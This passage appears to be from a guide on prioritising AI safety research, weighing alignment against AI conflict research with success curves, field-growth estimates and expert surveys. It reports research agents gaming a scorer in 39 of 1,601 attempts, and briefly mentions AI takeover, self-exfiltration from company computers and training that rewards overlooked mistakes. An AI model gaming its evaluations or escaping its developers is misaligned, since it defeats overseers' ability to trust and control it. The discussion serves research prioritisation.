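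If the range is right, tractability usually can't make up for a very large difference in stakes. If one problem has 300 times the stakes of another and both are equally neglected, the smaller problem must be more than 300 times as tractable to be the better choice. But a factor of 100 is still enough to reverse many closer comparisons, including the one between conflict research and alignment in the invented example, where the lead was less than sevenfold. The range also depends on where one draws a problem's boundaries.

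Kwa gives three exceptions:

- **Returns may not be logarithmic.** Clearing a pile of rubbish from a yard costs about the same per truckload from start to finish, so the work has linear returns.
- **The problem may have no solution.** The laws of physics might not allow teleportation.
- **There may be no plan of attack.** The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel or antigravity, despite the certain Nobel Prize, because nobody had any idea how to begin.

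### Research on AI that does not exist yet

Some safety work has nearly linear returns. Testing models for dangerous abilities, for instance, may take about as much effort for the tenth model as for the first. But people can't test a model before it exists, so this exception applies mostly to later work.

Returns on research done in advance can also depart from logarithmic because some of the necessary work may have to be done later. A commenter on Kwa's post gives the example of COVID vaccines. Nobody had spent anything on one at the start of the pandemic, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have vaccinated billions of people, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. If making a powerful AI system safe will take at least a thousand researcher-years of experiments on the finished system, doubling a ten-person field today can't solve the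 problem by itself. Doubling the field can still be valuable if it attracts more researchers later or helps them choose which experiments to run.

The lack of a plan of attack is probably the most serious exception for alignment. Another commenter notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups, saw no promising way to approach the core of the problem. AI conflict researchers have somewhere to start, since game theory and the study of international relations already explain why bargaining fails between people and states. But they can't yet check whether the AI systems that matter will bargain in the way those theories assume. Cotton-Barratt's version of the formula includes an extra factor for problems where success isn't plausible yet, such as sending people to other stars. That factor would be near zero for an agenda with no way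 to begin, however wide the range of possible difficulty.

A problem's expected tractability falls in proportion to the chance that it has no solution. For example, a 20 percent chance that nobody can align a superintelligent system reduces the expected tractability of alignment by only a fifth. Alignment would fall outside Kwa's range only if it were almost certain to be impossible.

Extra work could also do harm. One commenter cites the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser as saying that almost all the AI governance projects he looks into are as likely to be harmful as helpful. If the harms and benefits are also about the same size, a project's expected value is close to zero, even if it is certain to have a large effect. To estimate tractability, a funder therefore needs to know whether a doubling would help or harm, as well as how much it would change.

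### The success curve

In the threshold model, a doubling adds the same amount to the chance of success whether that chance is already 5 percent or 50 percent. A success curve is S-shaped instead, so effort achieves most when the outcome is in the balance. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dx}=p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success and $x$ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A small increase in $x$ therefore raises $p$ by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when $p$ is one half.

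The S-shape could also be a Gompertz curve, $p=\exp(-e^{-x})$, which has its steep rise earlier than the logistic curve and then levels off slowly. The table gives the gain in $p$, in percentage points, from increasing $x$ by 0.1 on each curve.

| Chance of success before the push | Gain on the logistic curve | Gain on the Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 3.41 |
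| 95% | 0.45 | 0.46 |

On the logistic curve, the same amount of extra work raises the chance of success about 24 times as much when that chance starts at 50 percent as when it starts at 1 percent. On the Gompertz curve, it raises it about six times as much. Both curves imply that scenarios of middling difficulty should get priority, but they differ a lot in how far they imply neglecting the nearly hopeless ones. There is no data on AI catastrophes with which to choose between the curves.

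A doubling of effort can also move $x$ further in some scenarios than in others. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the log-odds in a scenario with an even chance of success, and 0.6 in one with a 5 percent chance, perhaps because almost nobody has prepared for the second scenario. The chance of success then rises by 2.5 percentage points in the first scenario and nearly 4 in the second, so the harder scenario is more tractable.

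As with the city council vote, even odds overall can hide outcomes that are nearly settled. If half the plausible scenarios have a 95 percent chance of success and half have a 5 percent chance, a push of 0.1 gains less than 0.5 points in each. For small pushes on a logistic curve, the average gain is proportional to

$$E[p(1-p)]=\bar p(1-\bar p)-\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average chance of success. The more the chance varies between scenarios, the less a general push achieves.

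### Planning for the scenarios that respond most

Some people working on AI policy use the term "affectable worlds" for scenarios in which human choices make the most difference. If companies would make AI safe anyway, because unsafe products don't sell, extra alignment work adds little. It also adds little if alignment is so hard that only a halt to AI development would help. Extra work makes more difference in the scenarios between these two, where alignment takes a special effort that has a good chance of working.

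Scenarios in which alignment is middling in difficulty can matter most even if they are unlikely. Suppose the chance of success is 95 percent if alignment is easy, 50 percent if it is middling and 2 percent if it is hard, and that the middling case has a probability of only 10 percent while the other two have 45 percent each. If extra research raises the log-odds of success by the same small amount in all three cases, the middling case still accounts for almost half of the expected gain.

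But in the same scenario, one agenda can have a moderate chance of success while another has almost none. A world where alignment research is almost useless might be where work on an international halt matters most. Likewise, peace between AI systems could be nearly assured or nearly impossible in a world where alignment could succeed or fail. The funder therefore needs separate success curves for conflict research and alignment research.

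People disagree about whether the present situation is near the bottom of the curve. Anyone who puts the chance of avoiding AI takeover close to zero has to be confident about several open questions, such as whether capable AI systems naturally form ambitious goals, and whether easy precautions like using some AI systems to look for faults in others would work. People have also handled other threats, such as smallpox, with efforts that looked chaotic at the time. It is reasonable to think the chance would be above 10 percent even if the safety field never grew again. On a logistic curve, a push of 0.1 at 10 percent raises the chance by about 0.9 percentage points, more than a third of the most it could add anywhere on the curve. The main objection is that AI could so quickly become so much more capable than its supervisors that ordinary precautions would stop working before anyone had improved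 them.

#### Levels of difficulty

A funder needs to know which research would help in each scenario, and the labels "easy" and "hard" are too vague for that. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) ranks scenarios by the simplest technique that would align AI powerful enough to transform the world.

| Levels | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ordinary training, with careful feedback from people or from other AI systems |
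| 4–5 | Oversight in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone |
| 6–7 | Tools for examining a model's internal workings, then experiments on dangerous but contained systems |
| 8–9 | Theory worked out in advance, or a replacement for today's kind of machine learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

Martin suspects that difficulty jumps sharply between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. The follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), argues that the same amount of progress takes much more effort at level 7 than at level 3, partly because researchers can't yet produce the failures they are trying to prevent and have to work with toy models. Checking whether a technique has worked also takes more effort at higher levels. AI could reduce the effort needed by doing some of the research. Training with AI feedback, for example, is more complicated than training with human feedback,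 but may not be much harder for a company to carry out, because AI does part of the work.

A project can also have positive tractability in one scenario and negative tractability in another. Better training with human feedback could be enough at level 2, but at level 8 it could make a dangerous system more useful and make it look safe without fixing what is wrong with it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that such a project raises the chance of success by one percentage point in easy scenarios and lowers it by one point in hard ones. If easy scenarios have a probability of 60 percent, the expected gain is only 0.2 points. If they have a probability of 40 percent, the project has an expected loss of 0.2 points, which is a reason to oppose it.

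Martin takes up a suggestion from Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, to work on techniques just beyond those that people would develop anyway. This is sensible for someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy or is very unsure how hard it will be. The follow-up casts more doubt on this approach for people who expect alignment to be very hard. They may do better to start on the high levels, unless they need the simpler techniques to get there.

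#### When trial and error fails

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that if this works for alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to improve the odds should focus on the worlds where it doesn't work.

Iterative design could fail because nobody sees the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the number falls without the product improving. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human approval has the same flaw, since it rewards a system for mistakes that people overlook. Iterative design could also fail because nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol passed its laboratory tests because the harm took decades to appear.

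In terms of the success curve, this argument shows that extra work gains little where trial and error succeeds, but not that it gains more where trial and error fails. If the chance of survival is 95 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second, raising the log-odds by 0.1 adds about half a percentage point in both. Wentworth's conclusion holds only if the failing worlds are nearer to the middle of the curve or work on them is unusually neglected.

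They may not be nearer to the middle, because most technical progress has come from trial and error, and research without it is likely to be slow. However, trial and error can also work partly. Developers might have only one attempt to get the first truly dangerous system right, but still learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand. Researchers can also sometimes restate a problem so that they can test solutions on small examples. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could start with an AI system that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it accepts correction fully, but it predicts that an attempt to build a superintelligence this way would fail, and calls the idea reckless.

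The easy worlds may also be less safe than Wentworth assumes. A company in a hurry could fail to apply a technique that would have worked, or train a system to pursue a badly chosen goal. If such mistakes lower the chance of survival from 95 to 80 percent, a small push adds more than three times as much to that chance, and fairly ordinary work on testing and company practice becomes more valuable.

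#### Convenient assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, warns against repeatedly assuming that an obstacle will turn out not to exist and planning for the more hopeful scenario that remains. People who think the overall chance of success is very low may be tempted to do this. Lucky surprises do happen, but the particular one that a plan needs is much less likely, and each further assumption makes the scenario less likely still.

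The success curve limits how much this kind of planning can achieve. Suppose the overall chance of success is 5 percent, and a researcher keeps adding assumptions until the chance looks like 50 percent. The remaining scenario can have a probability of at most 10 percent, because otherwise it alone would bring the overall chance above 5 percent. A push of 0.1 that works only in that scenario raises the overall chance of success by at most 0.25 percentage points. If the researcher adds another assumption with an even chance of being true, and the chance of success within the scenario rises to 80 percent, the gain falls below 0.1 percentage points.

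Yudkowsky proposes measuring progress by the log-odds of survival instead. On that scale, an increase of 0.1 counts the same whether the probability of survival is 1 percent or 50 percent, so people no longer have a reason to imagine they are in the middle of the curve. This may help pessimists stay motivated and honest, but it is a poor way to choose between agendas, because what matters is the probability of survival. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objects to Yudkowsky's bleak framing and borrows a term from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand. A good player looks for all the outs and estimates how likely each one is before deciding how to play.

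## How can neglectedness in a future scenario be estimated?

Neglectedness depends on all the work people will do before they need a solution, so estimating it for a scenario means forecasting how a field will grow.

### Adding up future work

Suppose a field does one unit of work this year and grows by 20 percent a year. After $n$ years, the total is

$$R(n)=\frac{1.2^n-1}{0.2}$$

That is about 2.2 units after 2 years, 26 after 10 and 187 after 20. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra researcher-year is proportional to $1/R$. Other things being equal, if the problem becomes critical in 2 years, an extra researcher-year is worth about 12 times as much as if it takes 10 years, and about 85 times as much as if it takes 20. These factors depend heavily on the growth rate.

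| Annual growth | Total after 2 years | Total after 10 years | Total after 20 years | Value in 2-year scenario relative to 10-year | Value in 2-year scenario relative to 20-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 26 | 187 | 12 | 85 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 70 | 2,089 | 29 | 870 |

The table leaves out past work. If the amount of work in a field has always grown by 20 percent a year and is one unit this year, all previous years add up to five units. Adding those to each total reduces the factors of 12 and 85 to about 4.3 and 27. How much of the past work to include depends on how much of it is still useful. Some early AI safety research concerned systems quite unlike today's language models, so the right factor for the 10-year scenario is probably between 4 and 12.

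A short boom instead raises the factors of 12 and 85, because most of the newcomers arrive too late to help in the 2-year scenario. If the field doubles in each of the next two years and then returns to growing 20 percent a year, the factors become 23 and 172.

Growth matters less when comparing two agendas within one scenario. If AI conflict research and alignment both grow by 20 percent a year, the ratio between their totals barely changes, so today's headcounts are a decent guide. But if conflict research grows by 40 percent a year and alignment by 20 percent, the advantage that conflict research gets from neglectedness shrinks by a factor of 2.7 over ten years and 11 over twenty. That advantage was less than sevenfold in the invented example, so twenty years of faster growth would eliminate it.

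People will also switch problems once they know more about which scenario they are in. Suppose 500 people work on AI safety for the next twenty years, and powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty. If half of them prepare for each date, the early scenario gets 2,500 researcher-years. If ten years pass without powerful AI, all 500 can work on the later scenario, which ends up with 7,500. For each scenario to get 5,000, everyone would have to spend the first ten years on the early one. This example is too strict in assuming that preparing for one date doesn't help with the other, but it shows how an even split of today's researchers can leave one scenario with three times the effort of the other.

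### How fast is the field growing?

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of people working full time on AI safety rose from about 400 to 1,100, or 40 percent a year. Technical staff grew from about 300 to 600, or 26 percent a year, while policy, governance and advocacy staff grew from about 100 to 500. A curve fitted to the number of technical staff since 2010 gives growth of 21 percent a year, close to the rate in the example.

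These figures cover known AI safety organisations, and are rough even for those. They include 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where someone who works there would have put the number at 18, and 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, of whom perhaps a quarter work on the risks from advanced AI. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), notes from an attempt to map the field for the training programme MATS, describes further problems. One person appeared in a senior position at four organisations. Another organisation trains young researchers in several fields, and only 10 to 25 percent of its work concerns AI.

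Published research has grown faster than the headcount. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 370 AI safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. In 2026, two of the three had accepted a combined 999 before the third took place. Most of this work comes from people whom a headcount based on a list of safety organisations would leave out. Of 954 safety papers from 2026, only 150 had a clear link to a known safety organisation or funder.

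Funding has grown even faster. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, although some money is counted twice and several of the figures are guesses. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026.

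Research won't triple in a year just because the money does. Some of the new grants also pay for later years. For example, a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical lab, covers two years. Grantees will also spend part of the money on computing and higher salaries. After 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS concluded that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers was limiting how fast organisations could grow. Coefficient Giving values resources that arrive now above resources that arrive in two years, because organisations need months or years to hire and plan.

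For the next few years, growth of 40 percent a year or more seems more likely than 20 percent, but neither rate is reliable over twenty years. The field's 1,100 people in 2025 would grow to about 920,000 by 2045 at 40 percent, and to about 42,000 at 20 percent. A funder who needs a figure for a distant scenario should check whether the two rates lead to different choices of agenda.

AI conflict research is a small part of the field. The closest category in the conference data is multi-agent safety, with 45 papers since 2019, compared with 457 on training methods for alignment. But it is beginning to attract larger sums. Manifund lists a joint call for multi-agent safety research of up to $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others. It also lists Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its priorities, which include cooperation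 between advanced AI systems. Ten million dollars is about half a percent of what funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026, but it could make a field this small grow much faster than alignment.

### Research done by AI

Future effort also includes work by AI systems, which could soon exceed all human work on some problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

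Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, write it up and train the model for about half an hour on one AI chip. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and combined the results into one score, which was zero unless the method improved on every benchmark. It also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

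For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for the same benchmarks. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method did better on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

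The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because they could revise their methods and their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to see if it would score higher by chance.

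The cost matters most for neglectedness. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip it trained models on, and the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, one researcher's pay would run about 37 agents for the same number of hours. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a good researcher's, but on these tasks the researcher would be better value for money only if the agent's hour were worth less than a thirty-seventh as much.

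How automated work changes the comparison between scenarios depends on when it arrives. If a field of 1,000 people grows by 20 percent a year, and agents do the work of 100 researchers this year, doubling each year, the total is 2,500 researcher-years over 2 years and about 128,000 over 10. An extra researcher-year is then worth 51 times as much in the 2-year scenario as in the 10-year one, compared with 12 times as much without the agents.

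If most automated work instead comes in a burst just before the critical moment, whenever that is, and adds 10,000 researcher-years, the totals become 12,200 and about 36,000, and the factor falls to 3. The burst seems more realistic when the critical moment is the full automation of AI research, because systems that can do all of AI research can presumably do much of safety research too. Companies might still use them mainly to build more capable AI. In either case, an extra researcher-year today is a smaller share of the total than it would be if only human researchers were counted, unless it makes the later automated work more useful.

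#### Which agendas would become crowded?

The agents in this experiment needed a score to optimize, so problems with good public benchmarks, such as sycophancy and jailbreaks, could become crowded quickly. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to judge, such as how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't check themselves. Slow experiments would also limit agents. They can try hundreds of ideas when a training run takes half an hour, but could try far fewer if a failure only appeared after a model had been working for days.

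Some questions in AI conflict research are much easier to score than others. Agents could probably run thousands of simulated negotiations and train models to reach agreement more often, because a program can count the agreements. It's much harder to score answers about whether a promise would still bind a far more capable system, or whether a government would let AI negotiate for it in a crisis. If agents put a lot of effort into simulated bargaining, the field's total effort will rise sharply while these harder questions stay neglected, so a funder should estimate neglectedness separately for the two kinds of work.

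This could make people more valuable as test designers. When the agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise, so they needed several good tests of the same failure. People had to choose or build those tests. Someone who finds a way to measure a neglected problem could direct a lot of cheap agent labour at it.

### Deciding which work to count

People often overestimate neglectedness because they define a problem broadly when judging its stakes and narrowly when counting the effort. For example, many people, from auditors to political scientists, already do work that makes institutions wiser, but few describe their job as "improving institutional decision-making". The cause looks both huge and neglected if its stakes include the enormous value of wiser governments but only the people who use that label are counted as working on it.

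The same could happen with conflict between AI systems. The stakes might include every future war in which AI plays a part, while the headcount includes only people who describe their work as being about conflict between AI systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stakes of preventing all such conflict are 100. Specialists will work on it for 200 researcher-years, and diplomats, arms-control experts and economists will contribute another 1,800. The specialists' methods can address only a quarter of the problem.

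- Counting the whole problem and everyone's work gives 100/2,000, or 0.05 per researcher-year.
- Counting the specialists' quarter and their own work gives 25/200, or 0.125.
- Mixing the two gives 100/200, or 0.5, which is four to ten times too high.

Either of the first two definitions works if the tractability estimate uses the same one. The second is usually easier, because a funder can start with the kind of work a grant would pay for and ask how much of the problem that work could address.

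People also tend to overlook effort outside their own circle. They may not know about research in another country or an old attempt that failed and left no trace, and they easily forget work that hasn't started yet. They can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a neglected problem within a crowded field. For example, nuclear risk gets a fair amount of attention, but people who think nuclear winter gets too little can assess it as a separate problem, based on its own stakes and the number of people working on it.

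#### Unrepresentative slices

Nobody can add up all the work on a problem, so people compare problems using part of it, such as one country's spending in one year. This works if that part is a similar share of the total for both problems. For example, American spending on farmed animals and wildlife conservation would give the wrong ratio for the world if Americans cared unusually strongly about one of them, or if one relied much more on volunteers.

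Estimates based only on philanthropic grants, whose figures are public, leave out what companies spend on their own safety teams. That spending probably goes much more to alignment than to conflict between AI systems. If alignment received 50 times as much grant money as conflict research, and companies spent three times as much as grantmakers on alignment but nothing on conflict, the true ratio would be 200 to 1. Counting only grants would then understate the neglectedness of conflict research, relative to alignment, by a factor of four. Even the published totals have gaps. Manifund's table omits a commitment by the chipmaker Nvidia to give British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years.

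#### Limits on what an approach can solve

Some approaches could never solve the whole problem, even with unlimited funding. For example, alignment research can't bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero if someone can still build a dangerous system without using its results. If the best possible alignment research would remove 60 percent of that risk, and each doubling of effort removes 5 percent of that 60 percent, then each doubling removes only 3 percent of the total risk.

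Forgetting these limits can make a problem look better simply because someone has defined it more broadly. Suppose a project would vaccinate a particular 100 people. Now redefine the problem to include 100,000 others in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The stakes rise about a thousandfold, and neglectedness hardly changes because nobody was trying to reach the others. Someone who applies Kwa's hundredfold range mechanically will assume that tractability can't have fallen by more than a factor of 100, and so will score the project at least ten times higher than before, even though the money would vaccinate the same 100 people. Tractability has actually fallen by a factor of about a thousand, which cancels the increase in stakes.

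Broadening a problem's definition in a way that makes it score better is sometimes called a "cause-stuffing pump", but people can do it without meaning to. For example, "preventing war between AI systems" could include wars in the distant future that nobody today knows how to influence. 80,000 Hours warned of the opposite error, that narrow problems tend to score too well. Comparing problems of similar breadth reduces both errors, and it also helps to ask what the next grant would pay for. A broad definition is justified if the same work makes progress on many parts of the problem at once, as developing a reliable way to verify agreements might.

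### Can a problem be too neglected?

The formula makes an extra unit of work infinitely valuable at zero effort, so it must be wrong near zero. *A cause can be too neglected* gives the example of campaigning for fish used as bait, which almost nobody was doing. The first people to take up such a cause have no earlier research to build on and nobody to train them. They also have to persuade donors to care about something new to them, whereas money for an established cause can go straight to experienced organisations.

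The framework already covers this argument. If the first few researchers will spend their time getting started, then a given percentage increase in effort solves very little of the problem, and tractability is low. But this only helps people who actually lower their tractability estimate, and many instead treat "nobody works on this" as a point in a cause's favour.

Another reply is to measure neglectedness for an investment of the size one is considering, instead of for one extra dollar. Let $s$ be the cost of getting started and let returns be logarithmic after that, so that a total investment of $x$ solves a share $T\log_2(x/s)$ of the problem. With a start-up cost of $3 million and tractability of 5 percent per doubling, the results are:

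| Total investment | Share solved | Share solved per million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 0% |
| $4 million | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| $8 million | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| $30 million | 16.6% | 0.6% |

The return per dollar is highest when the investment is about 2.7 times the start-up cost. A funder with $8 million would therefore do better to put it all into one such field than to put $2 million into each of four. Start-up costs are lower when a new field can borrow from old ones. AI conflict research does this, so it probably costs less to start than you would guess from its headcount.

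Extreme neglect may also be a sign that a problem is intractable. Capable people may have looked at it, seen no way to make progress and moved on. That is a good reason to lower the tractability estimate, but lowering the neglectedness score as well would count the same evidence twice. The inference is weaker for new problems, which people may have ignored only because the technology didn't exist. To find out which explanation fits AI conflict research, a funder could ask people who used to work on it why they stopped.

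## What have expert surveys found about importance and tractability?

A funder can't judge alone how much progress another team would make on each of a hundred research problems, so several groups have asked researchers. The answers show roughly which work experts now favour, but they are less useful for comparing scenarios because most of the questions don't specify one.

### A survey of 105 research areas

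In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. 53 people did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Each picked the broad categories they knew about and rated the areas within them.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area" and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that spending about $10 million more on the area over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on its underlying challenges.

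O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability, which gives a score of up to 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the other 76. These are the top eleven, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
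| 2. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3. Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4. Monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5. Tests for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6. Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
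| 7. Measuring and testing how AI agents interact | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8. Security in multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9. Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10. Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
| 11. Safety and emergent behaviour in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |

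Respondents clearly preferred testing and monitoring to theory. They gave the lowest scores to research on why deep learning works as it does, and the mathematics of how training finds good solutions came last at 4.67.

AI conflict research has no category of its own, but much of it falls under multi-agent interactions, and all six areas in that category ranked in the top 18. They include tests of how well AI agents withstand coercion, and research on whether agents cooperate more when they can read each other's code. Some conflict research instead belongs under "cooperative AI and mechanism design", which covers contracts between AI agents and incentives for them to cooperate. The three areas in that category ranked 56th, 57th and 64th. The two categories differ mostly in importance, which averaged about 4.4 for the six multi-agent areas and 3.0 for the other three. Tractability averaged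 4.0 and 3.6. Since respondents chose which categories to rate, the two sets of ratings may come from different people with different standards.

Nine areas scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. Access control (restricting who can reach a model and how) had the widest gap, scoring 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Among the others, securing the supply chain for AI software and hardware scored 4.57 and 3.00, preventing a model from copying itself out of a company's computers scored 4.00 and 2.75, and eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) scored 4.25 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years. Ten million dollars may not cover the cost of getting started, in which case a low tractability rating is a poor guide to what $100 million would achieve.

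### How precise is the ranking?

Only three people rated the second-ranked area in the table, tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Two must have given it 5 for importance and the other 4. If one of them had rated its importance a point lower, its score would have fallen by about 1.4 and it would have come fifth. If someone had also rated its tractability a point lower, it would have come fourteenth.

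More raters make the ranking more reliable, but not enough to settle the order. The six or seven people who rated multi-agent security agreed unusually closely, but the standard error of its score, which measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of raters, is still about 1.4. Moving the score up or down by one standard error would put the topic in about fourth or sixteenth place.

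The published top fifteen also breaks the paper's own rule. O'Brien and colleagues say they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and research on how language models reason (3.50) fall short on tractability. Following the rule would replace them with transparency and communication between agents, which is closer to AI conflict research, and pluralistic value alignment, which means fitting AI to several value systems at once.

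Some averages hide strong disagreement. Twelve people rated research on AI architectures with mathematically verifiable safety, which ranked 45th, averaging 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability. Their ratings were the most scattered in the survey, with a standard deviation of more than 1.6 points on both questions. A funder would learn more from the arguments on each side than from the average.

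A funder can use the survey to rank tests for dangerous abilities relative to deep-learning theory, but not to decide whether multi-agent security should come before or after tests for cyberattack abilities.

### What did the ratings measure?

O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how much work each area already receives, but respondents may have taken it into account. The survey's tractability question concerns a fixed sum, whereas tractability in the formula concerns a proportional increase. An extra $10 million is about three and a half doublings for a field that would otherwise spend $1 million, but only about a seventh of a doubling for one that would spend $100 million. Respondents who considered this would have rated crowded fields lower, so multiplying their ratings by neglectedness would count crowding twice. If they ignored it, accounting for neglectedness would probably favour multi-agent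 work, which had a tenth as many papers as training methods for alignment in the conference data.

The importance question can't separate large benefits from far larger ones. Someone could strongly agree that one area would prevent a few hundred deaths and that another would prevent human extinction, and both would get a 5. The highest score in the survey is only 4.6 times the lowest, while 80,000 Hours allows for areas to differ by a factor of many thousands. Agreement ratings also combine the size of a benefit with the respondent's confidence in it. A respondent might choose "agree" instead of "strongly agree" because they are unsure of a huge benefit or because they are sure of a modest one. Multiplying two such ratings gives a reasonable shortlist, but an area that scores 20 isn't necessarily twice as valuable per dollar as one that scores 10.

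Respondents were also largely judging their own fields. The invitations went mainly to people who had written the papers O'Brien and colleagues used as examples of each area. Fifty-two of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of broad optimism, but most researchers probably think their own work is important and that $10 million would help. This bias can't explain all the ratings, since the few people who rated deep-learning theory gave parts of it only 2 out of 5 for importance.

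Low response affected fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability the most. Every area in that group received fewer than the minimum number of ratings, so their absence from the ranking is not evidence of how valuable they are.

### Important projects and cheap ones

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, included both effort and neglectedness. The project was a collaboration between Irregular, an AI security company, the research institute RAND and several other organisations. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of 68 possible projects. Seven others rated the effort each would take, counting coordination and difficulty as well as money. Two researchers then searched for existing projects with the same aim, leaving out student work and anything too small to make substantial progress. The resulting formula was

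$$\text{cost-effectiveness}=\frac{\text{importance}}{\text{effort}\times(\text{existing projects}+1)}$$

One existing project halves the value of a new one, and nine reduce it to a tenth. This resembles logarithmic returns, except that a project with five staff counts as much as one with five hundred.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
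| Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Confidential computing, which protects a model while it runs | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| A public hub for AI security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Only the auditing protocols scored in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. The guidance hub, the most cost-effective project, scored less than a fifth as high on importance as the deterrence strategy. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the most cost-effective projects are mostly shared foundations, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

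The two rankings differ so much because effort and crowding vary far more than importance. Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five, while effort multiplied by crowding (importance divided by cost-effectiveness) varies by a factor of more than 400. The cost-effectiveness ranking is therefore mostly a list of projects that take little effort and haven't been done. That is useful for someone with a small budget, but a large funder could pay for the hub and still have nearly all its money left.

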